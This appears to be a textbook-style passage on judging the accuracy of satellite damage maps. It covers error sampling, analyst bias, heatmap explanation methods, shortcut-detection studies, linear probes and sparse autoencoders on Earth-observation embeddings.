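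The same applies to outlines. If a network draws a 10 × 10 metre house half a metre too wide on every side, the outline measures 11 × 11 metres, and its area is 21% too large. On screen, at half-metre resolution, the difference is a single row of pixels around the house. It makes no difference to whether a crew finds the house, but it would add about a fifth to an estimate of floor area for a whole district of such houses. (Size errors matter in crater catalogues too, because scientists use the sizes to estimate a surface's age.)

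### What it means to find nothing wrong

In the earthquake example, the map has 2,000 false alarms and 3,600 misses, but the false alarms are much easier to find because they are marked on the map and make up a fifth of the flagged buildings. A person who checks ten random flagged buildings has an 89% chance of finding at least one false alarm. The misses are unmarked and spread among 90,000 unflagged buildings, so checking ten of those at random gives only a 34% chance of finding a miss.

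Suppose an analyst is more patient and examines 50 random unflagged buildings without making any mistakes. The map has missed 4% of the unflagged buildings, so each one has a 96% chance of being correctly mapped. The chance that all 50 are is

$$0.96^{50} \approx 0.13$$

About one analyst in eight would therefore find no missed buildings. An analyst would have to examine 74 buildings to bring the chance of finding none below 5%.

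The real analyst doesn't know that the rate is 4%, and has to reason backwards from a clean result. Let $p$ be the share of unflagged buildings that are actually destroyed, and let $n$ be the number examined. If $p$ is high, a clean sample is unlikely. The usual upper limit is the value of $p$ at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

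The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 50 buildings and no misses, the limit is about 6%. For 90,000 buildings, that means the map could have missed as many as 5,400 destroyed buildings, 1.5 times the number it actually missed. A sample of 300 with no misses would lower the limit to 1%, or 900 buildings. But a sample of 300 from this map would almost certainly include a miss, since the chance of finding none is about five in a million.

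This calculation works only if every unflagged building had the same chance of selection. People who browse a map tend to look at the city centre, places they know, or places where the image is clear. Suppose all 3,600 missed buildings are in one hillside district with 12,000 unflagged buildings. An analyst could examine 20,000 buildings elsewhere and find every one correctly mapped, but that result would put no limit on the number of misses on the hillside.

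Checking one randomly chosen screen isn't enough either. A screen of 50 neighbouring buildings has about an 87% chance of falling outside the hillside district and therefore showing no misses. Fifty buildings drawn separately from across the city would have only a 13% chance of including no misses. Neighbouring buildings tend to share the same errors, so a second building on the same screen adds less information than one elsewhere.

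Even when people find errors, they are poor at judging error rates by eye. When the agency in the earlier example lowered its threshold, user's accuracy fell from 80% to 74%. A random set of 40 flagged buildings would then contain about 10 false alarms instead of 8, but that number would vary by two or three between sets even if accuracy stayed the same. Telling the two maps apart requires counting errors in a larger sample, which is why mapmakers estimate accuracy from random samples.

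### The person doing the looking

The discussion so far has assumed an analyst who never makes mistakes. Real analysts do, and the map itself can cause some of them. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), using a simulated flight task and a computer aid that was usually but not always right. People with the aid missed events that it failed to point out, and they followed its wrong advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it. People without the aid did better on the monitoring part of the task.

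On a damage map, a red outline around a cluttered roof makes it easier for an analyst to believe that the roof has collapsed, and a building without an outline gives the analyst no reason to zoom in. One remedy is to have analysts judge each building from the images before they see whether the network flagged it. This takes longer than looking at the images and the map together, but it prevents the network's answer from influencing theirs.

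People also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to search for tools in cluttered pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. People who seldom find anything tend to give up sooner on each picture. The exact figures come from a laboratory task and may not apply to an analyst's daily work, but missed buildings on the damage map are also rare, at one in 25.

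Mistakes of this kind make a clean result weaker evidence. If the analyst recognises only half of the missed buildings in the sample, the chance of finding none in 50 rises from 13% to 36% ($0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$), and the upper limit doubles to about 12%, or 10,800 buildings. If the missed buildings have collapsed lower floors beneath an intact roof, the analyst may recognise almost none of them from above, and examining more of the same images will hardly help.

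The agency might decide to skip sampling and examine all 90,000 unflagged buildings. At five seconds each, that would take 125 hours, which several analysts could finish in a few days. They would find many of the missed buildings, but the rare-target effect would make them more likely to overlook others. If they overlooked a quarter of the misses, 900 destroyed buildings would still be missing from the list. Airport security services deal with this problem by inserting pictures of fake weapons among the real luggage scans. The agency could do the same by mixing in buildings it already knows are destroyed. The share of these that the analysts catch would also give the agency a rough idea of how many others they overlook, as long as the added buildings are about as hard to recognise.

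### Reviewing every flag

France's tax authority (DGFiP) tested software that searches for undeclared swimming pools. Its report on the trial, *L'intelligence artificielle au service de la lutte contre la fraude*, says that an official checks every possible anomaly before anyone contacts the owner, and that more than 94% of owners confirmed that their pool was taxable.

According to ActuIA's *IA et fraude fiscale*, however, a tax workers' union said that three or four in ten of the pools flagged in the test phase were wrong. The officials' check could explain the difference. If 35 of 100 flags are wrong, and officials discard 31 of those and keep all 65 genuine pools, 69 flags remain and 94% of them are right. In that case, the 94% would be mostly due to the officials' check.

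Neither figure covers pools that the software never flagged, because no official had a reason to look for them. In the department of Ardèche, newly taxed pools made up 12.8% of all taxed pools, compared with only 2.6% in Alpes-Maritimes. Owners in Alpes-Maritimes may have been more honest, or the software may have missed more pools there, for example under trees or in the shadow of buildings. The number of pools found is consistent with either explanation. Terrain may also make a difference. A union official quoted by ActuIA said that the mountains and dense housing of Réunion, a French island in the Indian Ocean, make aerial photographs there less precise.

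The tax authority could estimate fairly easily how many pools the software misses, because it already has records of hundreds of thousands of pools that owners declared. It could count how many of these the software finds. The result might be too favourable, because undeclared pools may be smaller or better hidden than declared ones. Some declared pools may also no longer exist, and these would be wrongly counted as misses. The authority's report on the trial doesn't give such an estimate.

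Buildings are harder to map than pools. Someone involved in the debate told The Connexion that experiments on buildings were "far from conclusive", and that transferring outlines automatically to the official property map was less accurate than sending surveyors. An official who compares an outline with a photograph can confirm that a building exists, but its boundary may still be in the wrong place on the property map.

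Reviewing every flag lets the earthquake agency remove false flags but not find missed buildings. Suppose analysts check all 10,000 flags and remove the 2,000 false ones. User's accuracy rises from 80% to 100%, and no crew makes a wasted trip. Producer's accuracy stays at 69% because the review doesn't include the 3,600 missed buildings. If the analysts also discard 400 genuine flags by mistake, producer's accuracy falls to about 66%.

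The review also makes the map's total less accurate. The original map flagged 10,000 buildings when 11,600 had been destroyed, so a budget based on it would have been 14% too low. False alarms in that count partly offset the misses. A perfect review removes the false alarms and lowers the count to 8,000, which would make the budget 31% too low. The reviewed list is better for sending out crews, but it should not be used to estimate the total.

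### When visible errors count for too much

People can also judge a map too harshly. Foody (2008), in *Harshness in image classification accuracy assessment*, mentions users who question a map's accuracy because of what they see in one small place, with complaints such as "that pixel is misclassified". He calls the evidence anecdotal and mentions it only in passing, in a paper mostly about how specialists judge maps. A resident of the earthquake city could easily react the same way. Someone who sees an undamaged school flagged as destroyed will reasonably doubt the rest of the map, even though some false flags are to be expected at 80% user's accuracy.

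Foody mainly argues that a map's accuracy should be judged against its purpose. Specialists often expect a map to be at least 85% accurate, a figure he traces to work in the 1970s that mapped broad classes, such as forest and farmland, from coarse images. In his example, researchers wanted to study how ash and sycamore trees were spaced in a mixed woodland. Their map could miss half the trees of the species they were studying, as long as false alarms stayed around 5%. Because the wood had so many other species, a map that met this need might have been only about 10% accurate overall, and anyone comparing it with the real wood would have seen errors everywhere.

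He also tested a conventional map in the same way. He took a grid of ground heights for a hilly area of north Wales and added errors small enough to satisfy a standard US rule for topographic maps. The altered heights still had a correlation of 0.997 with the originals. He then divided the heights into 10-metre bands and checked 1,678 points, as a specialist might check classes on a satellite map. Only 65.5% of the points were in the right band. Many of the others were in a neighbouring band, so their heights were only slightly wrong, but each still counted as a full error. With 30-metre bands, the share in the right band rose to 86.3%.

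Boundaries can make a satellite map look bad for a similar reason. Foody cites a land-cover map of Great Britain whose measured accuracy rose by about 25 percentage points, to 71%, when its assessors left out the areas near boundaries. Ragged edges are among the first things people notice when they zoom in, but they may matter little to someone who wants the total area of woodland, as long as the errors don't mostly add woodland or mostly remove it. People judge soil maps less strictly. Up to a quarter of an area marked as one soil on an official US map may be another soil, and Foody notes that specialists in satellite mapping often use maps from other fields without questioning them.

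Systematic errors that differ between districts can lead an agency to help the wrong district first. Suppose one district has 1,000 destroyed buildings and another has 500. If the map misses 31% in both, it shows 690 in the first and 345 in the second, so the order is right despite 465 misses. If it misses 70% in the first and 31% in the second, it shows 300 and 345, and the agency starts in the wrong place. Noticing that a school marked as destroyed is still standing would reveal an error in either case, but not whether the miss rates differ between the districts.

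## Heatmaps that show where the network looked

A finished map shows which buildings the network flagged, but not what in the image led to each flag. An analyst can investigate this with a heatmap, which colours every pixel by its contribution to the prediction, as estimated by a chosen method. Strong colour on broken masonry makes a flag look well founded, while strong colour on cloud suggests that the network used a shortcut. The network processes every pixel, so a heatmap doesn't literally show where it looked. The colours come from a separate calculation, and two methods can give quite different heatmaps for the same prediction.

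### How to make a heatmap

The simplest method measures how much a class score changes when one pixel changes slightly. Suppose that brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the score for "destroyed" from 2.000 to 2.003. The rate of change, called the gradient, is 0.3. If $S$ is the score and $x_{ijb}$ is the value in band $b$ of the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$, the pixel's heat is usually its largest gradient in any band, ignoring the sign:

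$$H_{ij} = \max_b \left| \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ijb}} \right|$$

The software gets all the gradients in a single pass backwards through the network, so it doesn't have to change the pixels one by one. It uses much the same method in training to calculate how to adjust the weights.

The gradient of the linear model $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ is $(w_1, w_2)$, as *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) points out, so the heatmap shows the model's whole rule. In a deep network, the gradient differs from image to image and describes only the effect of very small changes to the pixels. Suppose the score for "destroyed" rises with the number of rubble pixels up to 50 and then levels off. In an image with 200 rubble pixels, slightly changing any one of them doesn't affect the score, so all 200 have a gradient of zero and the heatmap leaves the rubble blank.

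A popular alternative comes from *Grad-CAM* (2016). It works on any network built from sliding filters, without changes to the design or retraining. Each channel in a late layer of such a network forms a small grid of values, called a feature map. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the value of feature map $k$ at position $(i,j)$, and let $Z$ be the number of positions. The method first averages the gradient of the class score over each feature map:

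$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

It then multiplies each feature map by its average, adds up the results and sets negative values to zero:

$$H_{ij} = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

Suppose there are only two feature maps, each with four positions. The first responds to rough texture and has an average gradient of 0.5. The second responds to vegetation and has an average gradient of −0.4.

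| Position | Texture map | Vegetation map | Weighted sum | Heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Top right | 0 | 3 | −1.2 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 1 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The software stretches this small grid over the full image, which is why Grad-CAM heatmaps look like soft blobs. In the U-Net described earlier, the coarsest layer has one position for every 16 × 16 pixels, or 8 × 8 metres at half-metre resolution. A small house would get only one or two values, too few to separate a roof from the rubble beside it.

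Averaging the gradients also loses information, as Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, show with a short derivation. Suppose two objects each cover $N$ positions of a feature map, with gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$, and the gradient is zero elsewhere. The feature map's weight is then

$$\alpha_k = \frac{N}{Z}(g_1 + g_2)$$

and the method applies this one number to both objects. If $g_1 = 1$ and $g_2 = -1$, the weight is zero, and the feature map adds nothing to the heatmap even though both objects affect the score. Klotz and colleagues also cite a scene with five aeroplanes in which Grad-CAM highlighted only one.

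Occlusion avoids gradients altogether. The software covers a patch of the image, runs the network again and records how far the score falls, then repeats this with the patch in other positions. A pixel's heat is the average fall over all the patches that included it:

$$H_{ij} = \frac{1}{n_{ij}} \sum_{\Omega \ni (i,j)} \big[ S(x) - S(x_\Omega) \big]$$

Here $x_\Omega$ is the image with patch $\Omega$ covered, and $n_{ij}$ is the number of patches that include the pixel. Klotz and colleagues moved a 50-pixel-wide square patch in steps of 10 pixels. The patch has 64 positions in an image 120 pixels wide, so each heatmap takes 64 extra runs of the network.

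Occlusion comes closer to what the analyst wants to know, because it measures how the network's score changes when part of the image is removed. But software has to fill the removed part with something else. When Klotz and colleagues covered part of a field with a black rectangle, the network's score for farmland rose from 0.90 to 0.99. The rest of the image still showed plenty of farmland, and networks respond unpredictably to images unlike their training data. On a damage map, a black patch might look like deep shadow or a burnt roof and raise the score for "destroyed". The problem is worse outside visible light, because some bands almost never record zero, the value that fills a black patch.

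### When every pixel has its own class

Researchers designed these methods for networks that give one answer per image. A segmentation network gives a score for each class at every pixel, so a tile of 512 × 512 pixels with two classes has 524,288 scores, and each could have its own heatmap. The analyst has to choose a region and combine its scores. Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, do this by averaging the class probability $p$ over the region $M$:

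$$s(x, M) = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{(i,j) \in M} p_{ij}(x)$$

In the earthquake example, $M$ could be one building's outline. The average is then the number the agency compares with its threshold to decide whether to flag the building. The heatmap still covers the whole tile, so it can highlight pixels outside the outline. If $M$ were the whole tile, the heatmap would mix the evidence for every building in the tile, and the largest buildings would count most.

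Sakib and colleagues note that people have judged segmentation heatmaps almost entirely by whether they look plausible. Their test replaces the hottest fifth of the pixels inside the region with an average colour and measures the percentage fall in the score. It then does the same outside the region. Suppose a building's score falls from 0.80 to 0.30 when the pixels inside are replaced, and from 0.80 to 0.72 when those outside are. The falls are 62.5% and 10%, and dividing the second by the first gives a "leakage" of 0.16. A heatmap does well if the first fall is large and the leakage is small.

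The researchers ran the test on everyday photographs with three segmentation networks. Heatmaps made by covering squares of the image did best, partly because the test also works by covering pixels. Gradient heatmaps were faster and changed less when the researchers altered the image slightly. A blend of the two produced larger falls inside the region than the better gradient method in all 17 runs.

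Low leakage is a questionable goal for an audit, though. If the damage network flags a sound house because its neighbours have collapsed, an accurate heatmap should highlight the neighbours strongly. A method that kept all the colour inside the house's outline would produce a tidier heatmap but hide the network's reliance on the neighbours.

### Tests with random weights

An edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines, can turn a photograph of a collapsed building into a convincing picture of broken walls without using any neural network. According to *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), the resemblance between such pictures and heatmaps led Julius Adebayo and his co-authors to propose the tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. If a method's heatmaps depend on what the network has learned, they should change when someone destroys that learning.

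In the first test, the researchers replaced the network's trained weights with random ones and compared the heatmaps before and after. They randomized the weights either all at once, in progressively more layers, or in one layer at a time. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes the second test as comparing a normally trained network with one trained on shuffled labels, which has nothing real to learn. The researchers measured the similarity of the heatmaps with several scores, including the correlation between their pixel rankings.

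According to the 2024 review, some popular methods gave much the same picture either way, including guided backpropagation and a combination of it with Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, which produces crisp outlines. Höhl and colleagues, who reviewed explanation methods for satellite and aerial images, go further, saying that most of the tested methods that work backwards through the network failed.

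*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later disputed what a failure means. If a picture contains only one object, heatmaps from a trained network and a random one may both highlight it because nothing else is there. The paper therefore used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain and guided backpropagation both highlighted that object, and their heatmaps clearly differed from those of a random network. So whether a method passes depends partly on the test pictures.

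Passing also shows only that a heatmap depends on the weights, not that it describes their effect correctly. Höhl and colleagues mention a study of satellite images in which Grad-CAM's heatmaps changed, as they should, when the researchers randomized the weights or shuffled the labels. But Grad-CAM did poorly when the researchers covered the pixels it had marked as important and checked whether the network's confidence fell.

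### Cues that nobody suspects

An auditor most needs to know whether heatmaps reveal a shortcut that nobody has thought of. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this by planting shortcuts in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. In the hand X-rays, where the task was to estimate bone age, they added a hospital tag to the images of one age group. They also tried a pattern of stripes and a blurred background.

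They then checked whether the networks had learned the cue by adding it to images that a network had put in other classes and counting how often the answer switched to the cue's class. They classified a network as relying on the shortcut if more than 85% switched, and as sound if fewer than 10% did. To compare heatmaps, they used a standard measure of how alike two images look, where 1 means identical. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

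| Comparison (hand X-rays, tag) | Plain gradient | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network, tagged image: heatmap against an ideal one that marks only the tag | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Sound network, tagged image: heatmap against the same ideal | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Shortcut network against sound network, untagged image | 0.37 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that heatmaps mark the tag when it is in the image and the network relies on it. But the scores in the second row are nearly as high, even though the sound network ignores the tag, so a bright tag on a heatmap is weak evidence that the network uses it. In the dog photographs, the plain gradient matched the ideal slightly better for the sound network (0.76) than for the one with the shortcut (0.71).

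The third row represents an analyst who doesn't know about the tag and sees only images without it. With guided backpropagation, the faulty network's heatmaps look much like the sound one's. The plain gradient's heatmaps did differ, scoring only 0.37, but this difference helps only someone who has both networks and knows which is sound. An analyst usually has one network, and two sound networks trained from different random seeds may also give different heatmaps.

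All the methods performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it. Haze over the earthquake city is more like the blur than the tag, because it has no outline and covers the same pixels as the buildings.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a user study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions, with or without an explanation, and rated how likely they were to recommend it from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The heatmaps came from SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over several noisy copies of an image. The researchers warned only some participants about possible shortcuts.

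Without an explanation, people gave the shortcut network a median score of 4. With heatmaps, they gave it a 3, whether or not they had been warned. The heatmaps seem to have made people slightly more doubtful, but 3 is the middle of the scale, and the researchers found no conclusive rejection of the network. The only group that rejected it, with a median of 2, had received both the warning and an explanation that scored the importance of named features, including the planted one.

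Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied the same year in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replacing the human viewer with a trained classifier. For each planted cue (a square, a stripe or noise over the whole image), they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They used heatmaps from 140 of these networks to train the classifier to tell the two kinds apart, then tested it on heatmaps from the other 60. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

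On simple flat shapes, the classifier was right about 80% of the time for the square, 83% for the stripe and 72% for the noise. On computer-drawn 3D scenes, it was right at least 98% of the time for all three. It did almost as well on 3D scenes that didn't contain the cue and came from a class where the researchers had never planted it. People could see nothing suspicious in the heatmaps for those scenes.

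Cardozo and colleagues also criticised the similarity scores in the earlier study. In their own trial, a heatmap of random noise scored 0.965 against the ideal, close to a perfect 1. Adebayo and colleagues had found a similarity close to zero between random images, so the measure apparently depends heavily on the images and how the software scales them. This criticism weakens the table above but doesn't affect the user study.

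The two results are compatible because participants in the user study had to notice a fault in an unfamiliar network, while the classifier was trained on heatmaps from 70 networks with exactly the same fault and 70 without it. To build such a classifier for haze, the earthquake agency would have to think of haze, plant it in training images and train many networks. Once it has thought of haze, it can test for it directly, without heatmaps. The classifier study doesn't show that a classifier trained on one cue would recognise another, which is what an auditor would need.

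### Planted cues in newer tests

Tests from 2025 and 2026 largely confirm that heatmaps can find a visible cue. In *Cluster Paths* (2025), animal pictures carried a square whose colour predicted the label. Four heatmap methods put almost all the credit on the square. When the colour didn't predict the label, the credit spread out.

The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports results from a similar exercise. A network trained with a planted marker was right on 98.0% of test images with the marker but 63.0% of those without it. An ordinary network scored 83.5% and 86.5%, respectively. When the marker-trained network was tested on marked images, the heatmap's hottest point fell on the marker 96% of the time with plain gradients and 100% with Grad-CAM. On clean images, it fell where the marker would have been 56% of the time with gradients and 92% with Grad-CAM.

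The 92% result suggests that a heatmap can sometimes expose a cue that isn't in the image. This doesn't contradict the 2022 results of Adebayo and colleagues, who didn't test Grad-CAM. An analyst who saw heat in the same empty spot in image after image would probably become suspicious. But the heatmaps exposed the marker because the network had tied it to one spot. As *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) points out, many real shortcuts move from image to image or appear rarely, and a shortcut may not show up in every heatmap even if the network always uses it.

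Sometimes a network makes an error because something is missing from the picture, and a heatmap can't highlight what isn't there. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that was trained on pictures with a planted patch and then often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. For one such mistake, Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the sheep. Tracing the error back to the training pictures that had influenced it most revealed the cause. If the earthquake network relied on haze and missed a collapsed building under clear skies, the heatmap might highlight a roof and a street without showing that the lack of haze had lowered the score.

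Auditors can also look for patterns across many heatmaps. Lapuschkin's team, for example, grouped similar heatmaps to find recurring shortcuts without naming them in advance. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) argues that most work of this kind still examines images one at a time and lacks a statistical test for the whole dataset. Its method divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by heat and tests whether the rankings differ between networks. The earthquake agency could more simply calculate how much of the heat falls outside each building's outline. If the share were 15% in most districts but 40% in one, that district would deserve a closer look. Haze would still be hard to find this way because it lies both inside and outside the outlines.

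Satellite images make it harder to tell a good heatmap from a bad one. Klotz and colleagues used ten quality scores to compare five heatmap methods and random noise on three sets of satellite images. On Sentinel-2 images from Europe, the best method scored 0.50 for putting its hottest pixels on the right kind of land cover, and noise scored 0.47. The best method led noise more clearly, 0.73 to 0.39, on a score that checks whether the credited pixels affect the prediction. But in one test of whether heatmaps stay stable when the image changes slightly, noise beat all five methods on two of the three image sets.

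The first of these scores fails when a single class, such as forest, fills an image, because any heatmap then gets full marks. Covering tests can also fail, because land cover repeats across an image. In one example, Klotz and colleagues covered the 10% of pixels with the most credit for farmland, and the network's score was still 0.98. They found that the stability scores were the most consistent, but a stable heatmap can still credit the wrong pixels.

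### How mapmakers use heatmaps

Höhl and colleagues counted which explanation methods researchers use with satellite and aerial data. The most common group, used in more than 94 papers, fits a simple model to the original model's behaviour around one prediction. LIME, a well-known example, covers random groups of pixels and estimates how much each group matters from the changes in the score. Most papers in this group explain models built from decision trees rather than image networks. Another 72 papers use methods that work backwards through a network, most often Grad-CAM and related methods, and 56 use occlusion or other ways of changing the input.

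Few of these papers test their explanations. Most show a handful of examples, which the reviewers describe as arbitrary or cherry-picked. The reviewers found only 15 studies that evaluated explanations with numerical scores. In one of these, researchers compared ten explanation methods on land-cover mapping and found that none was clearly best. The methods whose heatmaps changed least under small changes to the image, including occlusion and Grad-CAM, also produced the coarsest heatmaps.

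The reviewers found only one user study, and it didn't involve heatmaps. Five specialists in crop modelling rated the importance of a model's inputs, and the researchers compared these ratings with those from an explanation method. The specialists then said whether they agreed with the explanations. They understood the explanations and learned something about the models, but the reviewers warn that such explanations can also mislead. The study provides little evidence about whether an explanation would help specialists find an unexpected fault, because it had only five participants and they judged whether the explanations fit what they already believed.

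Heatmaps have helped in some projects. Höhl and colleagues describe a network that a team led by Beker trained on simulated data to detect ground movement around volcanoes. When the team applied Grad-CAM to real data, it found that the network wrongly detected movement in certain patterns that the simulations had left out. The team retrained the network on a mixture of simulated and real data, and the network's predictions improved. The researchers could recognise the errors from their knowledge of the data, and the heatmaps helped them work out the cause. The earthquake agency could use heatmaps in the same way to investigate false alarms that its crews report.

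### What a sensible heatmap leaves open

If the agency makes a heatmap for a flagged building and the colour is confined to the roof, the network may have responded to broken tiles, the roofing material or haze over the building. All three involve the same pixels, so the heatmap would look the same in each case and wouldn't show which property of those pixels affected the result.

The colours can also make a weak effect look strong, because software usually scales each heatmap so that its highest value gets the brightest colour. In one image from Klotz and colleagues, values reached 0.18 for urban land but only 0.02 for farmland, yet both heatmaps had the same brightest red after scaling.

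A heatmap also can't show whether the prediction is right, because the calculation uses only the image and the network, not a reference label. If a building's lower floors have collapsed under an intact roof, the heatmap for "standing" may mark the roof, just as it would for a sound building. All 3,600 missed buildings and all 2,000 false alarms could have sensible heatmaps. The agency couldn't calculate user's or producer's accuracy even from heatmaps of all 100,000 buildings.

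The analyst therefore has to judge a second image by eye, with the same weaknesses as before, and may prefer heatmaps that mark what a person would have looked at. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) explains that good overlap between a heatmap and the object doesn't show that the heatmap reflects the reasons for the prediction, although some researchers score heatmaps this way. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) warns that people may call a heatmap bad when it correctly shows a shortcut, because they expected to see the object. An agency that tries several methods and keeps the one with the most sensible-looking heatmaps could discard the one that exposed the fault.

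## Taking internal features apart, and building models that can be read

Broken tiles, roofing material and haze can produce the same heatmap but may produce different numbers inside the network. One response to opacity is to try to separate those numbers into properties a person could name. Another is to build the map from quantities that already have names, such as counts of buildings and trucks.

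### Linear probes

The simplest way to look for a property in an embedding is to try to predict it. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers, fitted to examples where someone knows the answer. Suppose the damage network computes an embedding $e_i$ of 64 numbers for building $i$ just before its final scores. The agency sets $y_i = 1$ if the building was under haze and $y_i = 0$ if it wasn't, then chooses the weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that minimise

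$$\sum_i (y_i - b - w \cdot e_i)^2 + \alpha \sum_j w_j^2$$

The second term keeps the weights small. The agency has to test the probe on other buildings, because 64 weights and a constant can fit almost any 65 labels nearly perfectly.

If the probe does well on new buildings, the embedding contains something that predicts haze, though it may not be haze itself. In the earlier example, haze covered 90% of the labelled destroyed buildings and 10% of the standing ones. A probe that detected only rubble would be right about haze nine times out of ten, even if the embedding did not represent haze at all. Fitting and testing the probe only on standing buildings would remove this particular confusion.

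Nor does a successful probe show that the network uses haze to flag buildings. If the final score is also a weighted sum, with weights $u$, the agency can test this by removing the haze direction. Let $v$ be the probe's weights, scaled to length one. Replacing $e$ with $e - (v \cdot e)\,v$ changes the score by

$$-(v \cdot e)(u \cdot v)$$

If $v \cdot e = 2$ and $u \cdot v = 0.3$, the score for "destroyed" falls by 0.6, but if $u \cdot v = 0$, the score doesn't change. The embedding may also encode haze in other directions, however, and the direction the agency removes may carry some information about rubble.

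A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is missing. If two numbers have the same sign under haze and opposite signs under clear sky, no weighted sum of them will separate the two conditions, but the sign of their product will.

A probe fitted in one region can also work poorly in others. Benson and colleagues used weighted sums of AlphaEarth's 64 numbers to predict canopy height. A probe fitted on five continents and tested on Europe accounted for 68% of the variation in height, while one fitted on Europe alone accounted for 34% of the variation elsewhere. The heights came from the CHMv2 map, so a probe could score well partly by reproducing that map's errors.

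### Sparse autoencoders

A probe tests for a concept the agency has already thought of, such as haze. A sparse autoencoder looks for recurring patterns without needing them named in advance. It turns an embedding into a much longer list of features, most of them zero, and is trained to rebuild the embedding from the few that are active. Ideally, each feature responds to one thing, such as water or tiled roofs.

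The first step, called encoding, computes the features $z$ from the embedding $e$ and sets negative values to zero. The second, decoding, adds up one fixed direction per feature, each multiplied by how active the feature is:

$$z = \max(0,\, W_{\text{enc}}\, e + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{e} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b$$

Training adjusts both steps to minimise the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

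The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises activity. The directions, which are the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, must all have length one. Otherwise training could avoid the second penalty by making the directions very long and the activities very small.

In the earlier example, two numbers represented rubble, bare soil and shadow, and the simple readings for rubble and soil both fell to about 0.5 when rubble lay on bare soil. If an autoencoder has found the three directions and gives rubble and soil the same activity $a$, the reconstruction error is $(1-a)^2$ and the activity penalty is $2\lambda a$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss is lowest at $a = 0.9$, so both materials show up clearly while shadow stays at zero. The penalty keeps the two values slightly below 1. A real encoder only approximates these best values, and it has to learn the directions from the data.

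Benson and colleagues trained autoencoders of this kind on the AlphaEarth and TESSERA embeddings for 2024. They used 210,000 squares of land worldwide, each 640 metres wide, and kept about 100,000 for testing. Their main models had 1,024 features, of which about 16 were active at each pixel. Besides the version above, they tried two variants that directly control the number of active features. BatchTopK keeps only the largest activities in each batch of pixels. Matryoshka does the same but also requires the first fifth of the features to reconstruct the embedding on their own, which should push broad concepts into that group.

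This needs only the published embeddings, so a mapmaker can do it for AlphaEarth without access to Google DeepMind's network. On one graphics processor, training took a median of 22 minutes for AlphaEarth and 58 minutes for TESSERA.

### Checking features against a random dictionary

Researchers who study language models often ask another language model to read the passages that activate a feature and describe what they have in common. There is no established equivalent for satellite pixels, so Benson and colleagues compared their features with 14 existing maps of land cover, roads, soils and similar classes. They also measured the distance over which each feature varies, since some concepts change from field to field and others only between climate zones.

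The most useful part of their protocol is a control autoencoder with fixed random directions, in which they trained only the encoder. This is similar to the random-weight tests for heatmaps. If random directions score as well as learned ones, the score can't be evidence of what the autoencoder has learned.

For reconstruction, they measured the share of the embeddings' variation that each method could reproduce with about 16 numbers per pixel:

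| Method | AlphaEarth | TESSERA |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of the original numbers | 32.5% | 12.4% |
| First 16 principal components | 69.6% | 51.9% |
| Autoencoder with random directions | 77.5% | 53.4% |
| Autoencoder with activity penalty | 93.4% | 82.8% |
| Matryoshka | 97.0% | 91.4% |
| BatchTopK | 97.3% | 91.9% |

The trained autoencoders beat every other method in the table, but the comparison somewhat favors them. They can use a different 16 features for each pixel, whereas the principal components in the table (the directions in which the data vary most) are the same 16 everywhere. When the researchers let each pixel use its own 16 strongest components from the full set, the share rose to 88% for AlphaEarth and 72% for TESSERA. So a good part of the autoencoders' advantage came from selecting features separately for each pixel.

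On the measure of meaning, the active Matryoshka features scored about the same as random directions: 88% of them were aligned with at most one of 20 groups of classes, compared with 89% of random directions. A typical AlphaEarth number was aligned with 12 groups. Most of the 88% were aligned with no group, and only 8%, or about 54 features, were aligned with exactly one.

Simple arithmetic explains why random directions did so well. Suppose a feature is either on or off, and is on for a share $t$ of the class and a share $f$ of other pixels. Its success rate at telling a pixel of the class from another pixel, with ties decided by a coin toss, is

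$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(t - f)$$

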